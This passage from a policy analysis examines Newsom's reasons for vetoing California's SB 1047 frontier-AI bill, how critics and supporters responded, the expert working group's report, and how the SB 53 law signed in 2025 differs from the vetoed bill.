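| Developers cannot control what users do | Nothing directly, but safety protocols "must be adopted" | No sign that he did |
| Existing criminal law is enough | No statute named; consequences for "bad actors" must be clear and enforceable | Not addressed |
| Models add little to the danger | He disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve, but wanted more evidence | Only the demand for evidence |
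| The physical steps are the right place for control | Nothing | Not addressed |

Newsom came closest to the opponents' argument when he complained that the bill ignored whether an AI system was "deployed in high-risk environments", made critical decisions or used sensitive data. Andrew Ng had similarly argued that the state should regulate applications. Both positions have the same weakness. A person at home who asks a chatbot about nerve agents is not in a high-risk environment, so a law that sorted systems by where businesses use them would miss the kind of misuse that SB 1047's weapons provisions were meant to prevent.

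Newsom also wrote that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them. This is a little misleading, because the bill placed duties on the model's developer, not on a shop that used the model to answer customers' emails. He may have meant that the developer would bear the cost of compliance even if its model did only harmless work, which is true.

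In his veto message, Newsom criticised SB 1047 for not taking into account the setting in which AI is used, but he did not say that the setting should be the only test. Fortune (2024) reported that he wanted a future bill to cover only AI in high-risk settings, which goes further than the message.

Newsom's call for "severe consequences for bad actors" sounds like Y Combinator's view that the law should punish people who abuse AI. But "bad actors" could also include reckless companies, and he listed the phrase with safety protocols and "proactive guardrails", so he evidently wanted precautions as well as punishment. He did not say who should adopt the protocols, but he probably meant developers, because SB 1047 used the term for the plan that each developer would have had to write.

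Newsom's position on the evidence was between Wiener's and Lofgren's. He disagreed with "those who say there's no problem here to solve", but he faulted the bill for lacking "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He did not define the phrase, which presumably means a study of how quickly models are improving and what dangers follow. Such a study would concern models rather than applications, and Wiener had already based much of his reply to Lofgren on this kind of trend.

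Newsom also rejected the view that only the federal government should act. He wrote that a "California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing. This was a change from 2021, when he vetoed AB 70, the gene synthesis bill, partly by citing the danger of a patchwork of rules. Lofgren commended the veto of SB 1047, though she still wanted federal rules. According to House Science Committee Democrats, she said, like Newsom, that any framework should rest on "empirical data".

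Newsom's veto message did not mention biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. The closest it came was referring to "national security risks" and to threats against critical infrastructure. It also did not mention synthesis screening or any other physical control. These omissions are weak evidence of his private views, since a governor doesn't have to answer every argument in a veto letter. But nobody can cite the message as an endorsement of the claim that criminal law and physical controls are enough.

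### Small models that may be as dangerous

Newsom objected mainly that SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that smaller, specialised ones "may emerge as equally or even more dangerous", and that the bill could therefore give the public a "false sense of security". He gave no example, but the tools for designing biological molecules that had worried NTIA would have been one.

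The objection counts against the bill's thresholds but not against model-level regulation in general. Suppose one model cost $200 million to train and another cost $2 million, but both would help an attacker equally. SB 1047 could have covered only the first. That is a reason to put duties on the second developer too, or to select models by what they can do in tests rather than by cost, but not to free the first developer from its duties.

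The objection would be stronger if the $2 million model were freely available. An attacker could use it instead, so safeguards on the expensive model would achieve little. Only a few companies can spend $100 million on a training run, but many companies and universities could spend $2 million, and supervising them all would be costly and probably ineffective. Controls on dangerous materials would then be more useful compared with duties on developers. This was the most useful argument that opponents of SB 1047 could have drawn from the message, but Newsom did not make it himself.

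Some details of the bill also support Newsom's complaint that "adaptability is critical." Officials could have adjusted the bill's computing thresholds, but only new legislation could have lowered its cost threshold. If cheap models had become capable of helping with weapons, the state could not have brought them under the bill. The exclusion for public information would also have let developers of large models give out the same information.

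Technical progress also gave Newsom some support. The AI researcher Ashwinee Panda called the message "remarkably prescient" in a comment reproduced by Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI and supported the bill. Panda expected dangerous abilities to appear in small models as more developers adopted distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one.

Six months after the veto, the experts whom Newsom had asked for advice listed Alibaba's QwQ-32B, which has about 32 billion parameters, among their examples of frontier models. It was almost certainly far below SB 1047's threshold of 10^26 training operations, since Meta's Llama 3.1-405B has more than twelve times as many parameters and still fell short of it. The list is evidence that smaller models can be highly capable in general, but not that QwQ-32B could help anyone make weapons.

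Distillation also gives regulators a reason to care about large models, because the small model learns from a large one. If the large model's developer has removed dangerous knowledge from it, less of that knowledge can pass to the small model. California could regulate large models this way only if their developers did business in the state.

### Replies from Wiener and Mowshowitz

In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, a statement his office released on the day of the veto, Wiener complained that Newsom had criticised the bill as one that "doesn't go far enough, yet goes too far". The two criticisms are compatible, because a rule can be expensive for the companies it covers and still protect the public poorly by leaving others out.

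Wiener called it "patently absurd" to suggest that the bill had no empirical basis, since some of the leading minds in AI had helped to write it. That doesn't quite answer Newsom, because experts can write a bill about a danger that nobody has measured well, and the measurements available in 2024 were small and inconclusive. Wiener was more persuasive about the consequences of the veto, which he said left companies building extremely powerful technology with "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers". He added that voluntary commitments rarely work out well for the public.

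Wiener also said that he would have welcomed Newsom's criticisms while the bill could still be amended. He told KQED, in *California Blinks*, that the governor's office had not engaged with his own office while the bill was before the legislature, although he had met opponents including Andreessen Horowitz and several Stanford professors. This is only Wiener's account, but if it is accurate, it weakens the case that Newsom vetoed the bill because it left out small models, since he could have asked for wider coverage in the spring.

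Mowshowitz went through the message line by line and concluded that the objection was insincere. He argued that Newsom would have been more likely to veto a broader bill with a lower threshold. He suspected that the real reasons were lobbying, Newsom's presidential ambitions and worry about the industry. He quoted the journalist Kelsey Piper, who also doubted that anyone in California believed the stated reason, and another critic, Michael Cohen, who pointed out that the state could have begun with the largest models and extended the law later.

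Mowshowitz also pointed out that Newsom wrote that safety protocols must be adopted, and that SB 1047 mainly required developers to write, publish and follow one. That summary understated the rest of the bill, which also forbade releases that posed an unreasonable risk. But Newsom did reject a bill containing something he said he wanted, without explaining what was wrong with the bill's version.

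He thought regulating uses would fail against catastrophic risks because people can turn a capable general-purpose model to almost any purpose, and because nobody can enforce restrictions on an open-weight model once it is released. He also warned start-ups that they would like such rules less than SB 1047, because they were too small for the bill to cover, but a law on uses would apply to any business that used AI for a listed purpose. He expected the list to grow, as he thought it had in the European Union's AI Act.

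Dean Ball, a policy writer who had criticised SB 1047, shared this worry. He pointed to an existing California rule that requires would-be government contractors to document all their uses of generative AI. Ball also thought at least some of Newsom's words were sincere, and Mowshowitz said he had found nobody else who did.

Some of the praise for the veto did not fit the message either. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) quotes Nancy Pelosi thanking Newsom for enabling "small entrepreneurs and academia — not big tech — to dominate". But Newsom had just criticised the bill for not covering small models. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, noted that the size threshold was meant partly to spare small companies.

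Newsom can be defended without assuming that he wanted a stricter bill. He may have believed that SB 1047 would impose real costs on California's most valuable industry in return for uncertain protection, and that the first law of its kind would be hard to replace. On that view, the gap in coverage was one reason the bill offered too little protection to justify its costs. He might still have vetoed a bill that closed the gap, since it would have cost more. This reading fits the letter, although Newsom did not explicitly compare costs and benefits himself.

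### How far the opponents moved Newsom

Newsom had described his doubts publicly on 17 September at a San Francisco conference held by the software company Salesforce. He said he was worried about the "chilling effect, particularly in the open source community", according to TechCrunch's *Governor Newsom on California AI bill SB 1047* (2024). He wanted to distinguish demonstrable risks from hypothetical ones and added, "I can't solve for everything. What can we solve for?" Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He's Concerned About 'Chilling Effect' of AI Bill* (2024) reported that he called some of the other AI bills on his desk "more surgical".

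Newsom was less hostile to the bill than these remarks suggest. He acknowledged a responsibility to address "some of the more extreme concerns", which he said even AI's strongest promoters shared. TechCrunch also understood him to say that people had probably exaggerated how much the bill would immediately disrupt the industry. He worried more about the effect of signing several wrong bills over a few years.

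Some of Newsom's language matches the opponents'. The eight members of Congress who wrote to him on 15 August had contrasted "hypothetical existential risks" with "demonstrable AI risks" such as deepfakes, as Roll Call reported. In her own letter of 7 August, Lofgren had asked for regulation of "demonstrable risks to public safety". Newsom used the same phrase in the veto message when he praised the work of the U.S. AI Safety Institute. He or his staff may have taken it from her, but the phrase is ordinary enough that they could have come up with it themselves.

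The California Chamber of Commerce had asked for a veto because of "unrealistic guarantees", liability regardless of fault, identity checks on computing customers and shutdown requirements. Newsom gave none of these reasons in his message, and he did not repeat his own concern about open-source developers. If the opponents persuaded him, they seem to have done so mainly with their warnings about innovation. He did not argue in his remarks or his letter that developers cannot control what users do or that criminal law is sufficient.

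The Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024) reports that Facebook and Google together spent nearly $800,000 lobbying California officials in the first half of the year, on SB 1047 and dozens of other policies. More than half a dozen technology executives and investors had each given over $100,000 to Newsom's campaign against his recall. Newsom told the newspaper that the decision on a bill like this depended on "who the last person on the call was", but did not say who that was.

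None of this proves that money or friendship decided the veto. Supporters of the bill lobbied Newsom too. *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (Los Angeles Times, 2024) describes a letter signed by more than 125 people in the entertainment industry. That same year, Newsom signed a bill against addictive social media feeds for children over the opposition of Chamber of Progress and NetChoice, both of which also opposed SB 1047. Thad Kousser, a political scientist at UC San Diego, gave KQED a simpler explanation, that officials who could not judge the technical claims may have heard many industry voices warn of harm and decided that a veto was safer.

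The opponents believed they had won. *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source*, an article from Ng's company DeepLearning.AI, praised Newsom's emphasis on evidence. It thanked Yann LeCun and Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, among others it considered instrumental in defeating the bill. Campaigners are often tempted to take credit for the result they wanted, so the article is better evidence that they were pleased with the veto than that they influenced it.

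Mowshowitz tried to use market prices to test the claim that the bill would cause economic harm. On 17 September, traders on the betting site Polymarket cut the bill's chance of becoming law from 46 percent to 20 percent. He saw no unusual movement in the shares of large AI companies then or after the veto. He argued that if investors had expected the bill to cripple AI, at least Nvidia's shares should have risen both times. This is reasonable evidence against the most extreme warnings, but weak evidence about harm to start-ups or open-source developers, which would hardly affect the share price of a global chip maker.

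### What Newsom did on the day of the veto

Newsom announced several other measures with the veto. *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024) lists 17 AI bills he had signed in the previous 30 days. Some of them punish misuse, as the opponents of SB 1047 wanted. SB 926, for example, made it a crime to distribute a sexual deepfake that causes its subject serious distress.

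Two other bills that Newsom signed do regulate at the model level. AB 2013 requires AI developers to publish information about their training data, and SB 942 requires developers of certain systems to mark the systems' output. Both duties apply whether or not anybody misuses the system. Mowshowitz observed that AB 2013 also covers open models and has no exception for small developers. Newsom therefore did not accept the general principle that the state should regulate conduct and leave developers alone. He may still have accepted a duty to publish information while objecting to a duty to prevent other people's crimes.

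Only one of the 17 bills, SB 896, dealt with catastrophes. It requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to assess how generative AI might threaten critical infrastructure, including threats that "could lead to mass casualty events". The office was already working with companies that build frontier models to assess threats to energy infrastructure, and Newsom told it to study water next and then communications. These studies could help utilities prepare for a cyberattack, but they put no duty on developers, and infrastructure operators can do little about someone growing a pathogen.

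Newsom also asked three experts to help California develop "workable guardrails": Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Li had publicly opposed SB 1047, and Fortune noted that her start-up, World Labs, had raised $230 million. Her appointment shows that Newsom respected a leading opponent, but it is weaker evidence that the campaign against the bill changed his mind, because his office said the project built on a partnership with Stanford and Berkeley dating from his 2023 executive order.

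### The California Report

The group published its final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, on 17 June 2025. In it, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) wrote that they did not argue for or against any particular bill. Rishi Bommasani, one of the two lead writers, had also co-written the 2024 paper on marginal risk that Lofgren cited against SB 1047. The draft's reviewers included Yoshua Bengio and Lawrence Lessig, who had supported the bill, and Arvind Narayanan, who had argued that safety is not a property of models.

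Bommasani and colleagues advised a "trust but verify" approach. They recommended that companies publish information about their models, that the law protect whistleblowers and outside testers, and that companies or users report harmful incidents after a model's release. These measures concern the companies that build models, but don't require the state to decide in advance which models are safe. Bommasani and colleagues also thought that existing regulators could deal with some of the problems that incident reports revealed, perhaps without new powers specific to AI, which gives limited support to the opponents' second premise.

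The experts also gave Newsom a broader idea of evidence than he had seemed to use in September, when he contrasted demonstrable risks with hypothetical ones. Bommasani and colleagues wrote that policy should draw on "not only observed harms" but also prediction, simulation, historical comparison and tests in which people try to make a system misbehave. By that standard, a legislature can regulate a danger that has not yet harmed anyone, such as AI-assisted mass-casualty attacks, so long as it has reasoned carefully about why the danger is likely.

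In his veto message, Newsom asked whether a law should use cost and computation or a system's actual risks. His expert working group was more sympathetic to thresholds than he had been. It called them "often imperfect but necessary tools" and advised lawmakers to update the numbers or replace the measure itself as technology changed. Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025) reported that the group thought training compute might be the "most attractive option". The group considered computation a crude but usable way to choose which developers should have duties.

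### What returned in SB 53

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, drew on the report, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. The Office of the Governor of California (2025) described it as putting guardrails on the "development" of frontier models, whereas in 2024 the office had written about guardrails for their "deployment". The office may not have chosen either word carefully, but "development" is accurate because SB 53 puts its duties on the companies that train models.

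| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million in training compute | Over 10^26 operations, with no minimum cost |
| Companies with the main duties | Any developer of such a model | Developers with yearly revenue above $500 million |
| Weapons harm | "Mass casualties" from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon | More than 50 people dead or seriously hurt, or over $1 billion in damage, after "expert-level assistance" with such a weapon |
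| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes |
| Duty of reasonable care | Yes | No |
| Ban on unreasonably risky releases | Yes | No |
| Ability to shut the model down | Yes | No |
| Outside audit | Every year | Not required |
| Reporting of serious incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | 10 percent of the cost of training compute, then 30 percent | $1 million per violation |

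As enacted, *SB 53* (GovBuddy, 2025) requires a large developer to publish a "frontier AI framework" and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, how it reduces that risk, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects unreleased models from theft. The company must publish summaries of its risk assessments before or when it releases a new frontier model, and regularly send the state summaries of any risks from using its models internally.

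A developer that trains a frontier model but earns less than $500 million a year has lighter duties. It must publish basic facts about the model, report serious incidents and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The civil penalties apply only to large developers, so the state has few ways to enforce these duties against smaller developers.

SB 1047 and SB 53 differ most when a company's tests show that a model could give expert help with a pathogen to a terrorist. Under SB 1047, the company could not have released the model if an unreasonable risk remained. Under SB 53, it must publish a summary of its findings and follow its own framework. If the company promised strong safeguards in that framework and left them out, the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million. If it promised very little, it could release the model without breaking the law. According to a California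 State Assembly analysis of an earlier version, the bill prescribed no particular standards and developers only had to explain "whether and how" they managed catastrophic risks.

In SB 53's findings, legislators declared that safety "will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care", in proportion to the foreseeable risks, but a finding creates no duty that the state can enforce. The law leaves duties under other laws in place, so victims could still sue a careless developer for negligence, much as they could have before. They might also have better evidence, since the company's published plan would show which dangers it had known about.

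A $1 million penalty is at most 0.2 percent of the yearly revenue of any company that could face it. But unlike SB 1047, SB 53 lets the Attorney General seek a penalty without harm or an imminent threat, as soon as a large developer breaks its own framework or misleads the public. SB 53 resembles Anthropic's July 2024 proposal, including the 15-day deadline for reporting incidents, but it omits the liability for inadequate plans that Anthropic had relied on to deter carelessness.

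Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* interprets SB 53 as a decision to start with transparency and gather evidence for later regulation. That matches what Newsom had asked for and falls between Lofgren's and Wiener's positions on the burden of proof. SB 53 requires the largest developers to disclose what they find but lets them decide how thoroughly to investigate.

### SB 53 and the reasons for the veto

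Two of Newsom's criticisms of SB 1047 also apply to SB 53. The new law uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations, so it too misses small, specialised models. It does not consider whether a company uses a model in a high-risk environment, and it covers large models that perform only basic functions. It has a slightly wider reach because it drops the minimum cost, but its revenue test spares smaller companies most of the duties.

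SB 53 is also less adaptable than SB 1047 in one respect, because even changing the operation count will require another law. The Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the definitions each year, starting by January 2027. But it can suggest replacing the revenue test or the measure of computing power, while SB 1047 gave officials no such role for its cost minimum.

These similarities suggest that the thresholds were not why Newsom vetoed SB 1047. The obvious difference between the two bills is how much they require of developers, which supports Mowshowitz's suspicion that the burden on industry mattered more than the gap in coverage. Still, this is an inference from two decisions a year apart. In between, experts Newsom had chosen endorsed thresholds in a report, models improved, and the federal order that had required some disclosures from AI companies ceased to be in effect.

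SB 53 also addresses the "false sense of security" more openly than SB 1047 did. Its findings warn that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that "additional legislation may be needed". The public can learn from this warning what the law leaves out, although the warning alone does not make anyone safer. The findings also name biological attacks, which Newsom did not mention in his veto message.

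Mowshowitz may have been right about Newsom's motives, but his forecast was less accurate. He had predicted that opponents would probably never get a more "light touch" bill than SB 1047, and he feared that rules on particular uses would replace it. A year later, California adopted a lighter law that was still based on models and computing power. He had allowed that Newsom might change his position.

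Industry resistance to SB 53 was also weaker than it had been to SB 1047. Politico's *Newsom suggests he will sign major California AI bill* (2025) reported that the major AI labs did not publicly oppose SB 53 and that Anthropic backed it. If Politico counted Meta among those labs, Meta had moved from open opposition to public silence. Andreessen Horowitz is an investor, not a lab, so Politico's statement doesn't show whether it opposed the bill.

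Meta's main complaint in 2024 was liability for what users do. SB 53 creates no such liability, and it lets a company release an open-weight model once it has published the required documents, so Meta had much less to object to. Andreessen Horowitz had opposed any regulation of AI at the level of the model. SB 53 does regulate models, although most of the start-ups the firm invests in earn too little for the main duties to apply.
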